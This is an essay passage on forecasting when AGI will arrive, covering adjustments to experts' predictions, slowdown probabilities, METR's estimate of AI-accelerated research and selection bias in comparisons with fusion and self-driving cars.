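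Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 that October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Multiplying his latest wait of two to three years by one to three, following Todd's rule, gives a range from late 2028 to 2035. The rule is less reliable for AGI because it comes from forecasts that fell due within months. Technology forecast to arrive in six months often already exists in a laboratory, while AGI may depend on discoveries nobody has made. Hassabis says continuous learning, memory and consistency still need work. He has also acknowledged that he speaks urgently partly to make governments and economists pay attention.

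A predicted date is still some evidence after it has been discounted. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research soon. It reasons that if nobody at the AI companies believed AI could replace their programmers by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it won't, so their belief that it can must count slightly in favour.

### Construction, regulation and deliberate delay

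AI researchers get results from a new model in weeks or months and then train another, so forecasters can learn from repeated trials. They could do the same with the National Ignition Facility and electric rockets, but they can't yet with ITER.

Self-driving software has to run on a computer that fits inside the car and doesn't drain its battery, a physical limit that mostly doesn't apply to AI in a data centre. Engineers therefore couldn't simply make the network a thousand times larger, which is roughly how language models improved for years.

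AI needs chips, power and buildings, which take time to produce. Christiano told an audience in Toronto that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and faces more computing bottlenecks, so AI research may be harder to automate than proofs were (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He saw no evidence that a slowdown would come within four years, though he thought the present pace could not last indefinitely. If computing power becomes the limit, forecasters should look at construction schedules for data centres, where the record of large projects applies fully.

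Regulation slowed robotaxis city by city because each service needed permission to carry passengers. A company can generally use a new AI model in its own research without a similar permit, so such rules delay the public's use of AI more than its invention. A treaty or an agreed pause would stop the research itself. Lifland and colleagues call for one in their November update, and Christiano has called for a pause in improving the algorithms until security is better.

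Forecasts that assume no slowdown therefore need adjusting before anyone plans around them. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if there is no serious slowdown. She puts the chance of a serious slowdown at 30%, and the chance of AGI by that date at only 5% if one occurs. Her overall forecast should be about 37%.

### AI that speeds up its own development

AI systems already write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors. Fusion reactors and robotaxis have not helped improve their own technology in this way. If AI's help makes AI research much faster, arrival dates based on the historical pace will be too late.

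METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. It used an index that combines the company's scores on many tests. From October 2025 the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, or roughly 29 points a year instead of 15, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level, the figure that Lifland and colleagues adopted.

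There are good reasons for caution about that number. Most of the tests behind the index have clear goals and checkable results, and AI has advanced fastest on such tasks. METR itself described the 80% as a guess. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also notes that Anthropic had parts of the analysis redacted, including the part on bottlenecks. In the number's favor, METR saw unreleased models. Without those, an outsider could have argued that progress had jumped once in early 2026 and then continued at its old rate. A later METR post about public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

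A speed-up matters far more if it is still growing. If AGI is ten years away at the historical pace, it is 5.9 years away at a constant 1.7 times that pace, and 2.3 years away if the pace starts at 1.7 times and doubles every year. A single measurement can't distinguish between these cases. When Lifland and colleagues fitted their model to the 1.7 figure alone, its median for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Adding an estimate that the figure had been 1.2 in May moved the predictions later, because it implied slower growth than the model had assumed. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

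Under their model, a speed-up of this size by November had less than a 4% chance, so the report was also evidence that the model was wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how noisy METR's estimate is. Suppose they had been 70% confident that the model was right, and thought METR had a 30% chance of reporting such a figure if it was wrong. If METR had only a 4% chance of reporting it when the model was right, their confidence should fall to 24%. If measurement error raises that 4% to 10%, their confidence should fall only to 44%.

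*Quickly, There's No Time* accepts the direction of the revision but questions its timing. OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, so anyone who believed them should have revised their forecasts before METR confirmed it. Forecasters who had discounted the companies' claims as self-interested can fairly reply that an independent check deserves more weight than another claim. But they should still have allowed some chance that the check would agree with the companies, so part of the revision was due earlier. The paper puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

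If AI keeps speeding up research, the long wait for fusion becomes a worse guide to when AGI will arrive. Past failures matter much less when the yearly chance of arrival grows exponentially, as it might if each generation of AI shortened the work on the next. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the next two years mainly because they disagree about whether this growth will last, and the history of fusion and self-driving cars can't settle that.

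### Why fusion and driving are a biased sample

People choose fusion and driverless cars as comparisons for AGI because both are famous for being late, so their missed dates are weak evidence of how often technologies are late. Suppose one person thinks that half of ambitious technologies miss their dates and another thinks that 90% do. If two technologies picked at random had both missed, the result would favour the second estimate by 0.81 to 0.25, or about 3.2 to one. If the two were instead picked from a list of technologies that had missed, both misses would be certain under either estimate, so the result would favour neither.

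Technologies also drop off the list of overdue technologies once they work, because people stop joking about when they will arrive. Fye and Charbonneau's study of past forecasts is less affected by this selection bias, and the events in it that did happen were about as likely to come early as late.

A writer can use SpaceX's rockets to argue either that sceptics lack imagination or that engineers overpromise, depending on which rocket they choose. Falcon 9 had flown 46 times in its first eight years when Brooks published his predictions in 2018. It flew more than 500 times in the next eight, which Brooks admits he did not foresee. Over the same period, the company's much larger Starship failed to reach orbit, which was slower progress than even Brooks had expected.

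The list of benchmarks that AI passed earlier than forecast is also biased. Researchers tend to write benchmarks for abilities just out of reach, so AI passes them sooner than it would solve the average unsolved problem. Articles about surprising progress are written after the surprise, so the forecasts they cite tend to be ones that failed. Questions that a panel answered before anyone knew the outcome avoid this second bias. Todd made five such forecasts, of which three were within his stated range and two were much too slow. They are a small sample from one person, but nobody picked them because they had failed.

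Fusion power and self-driving cars can still help explain why forecast dates slip, even though they are a biased sample, chosen because they were late. Estimating how late AGI is likely to be requires examples chosen without regard to whether they were late, such as every technology in a given survey of arrival dates.
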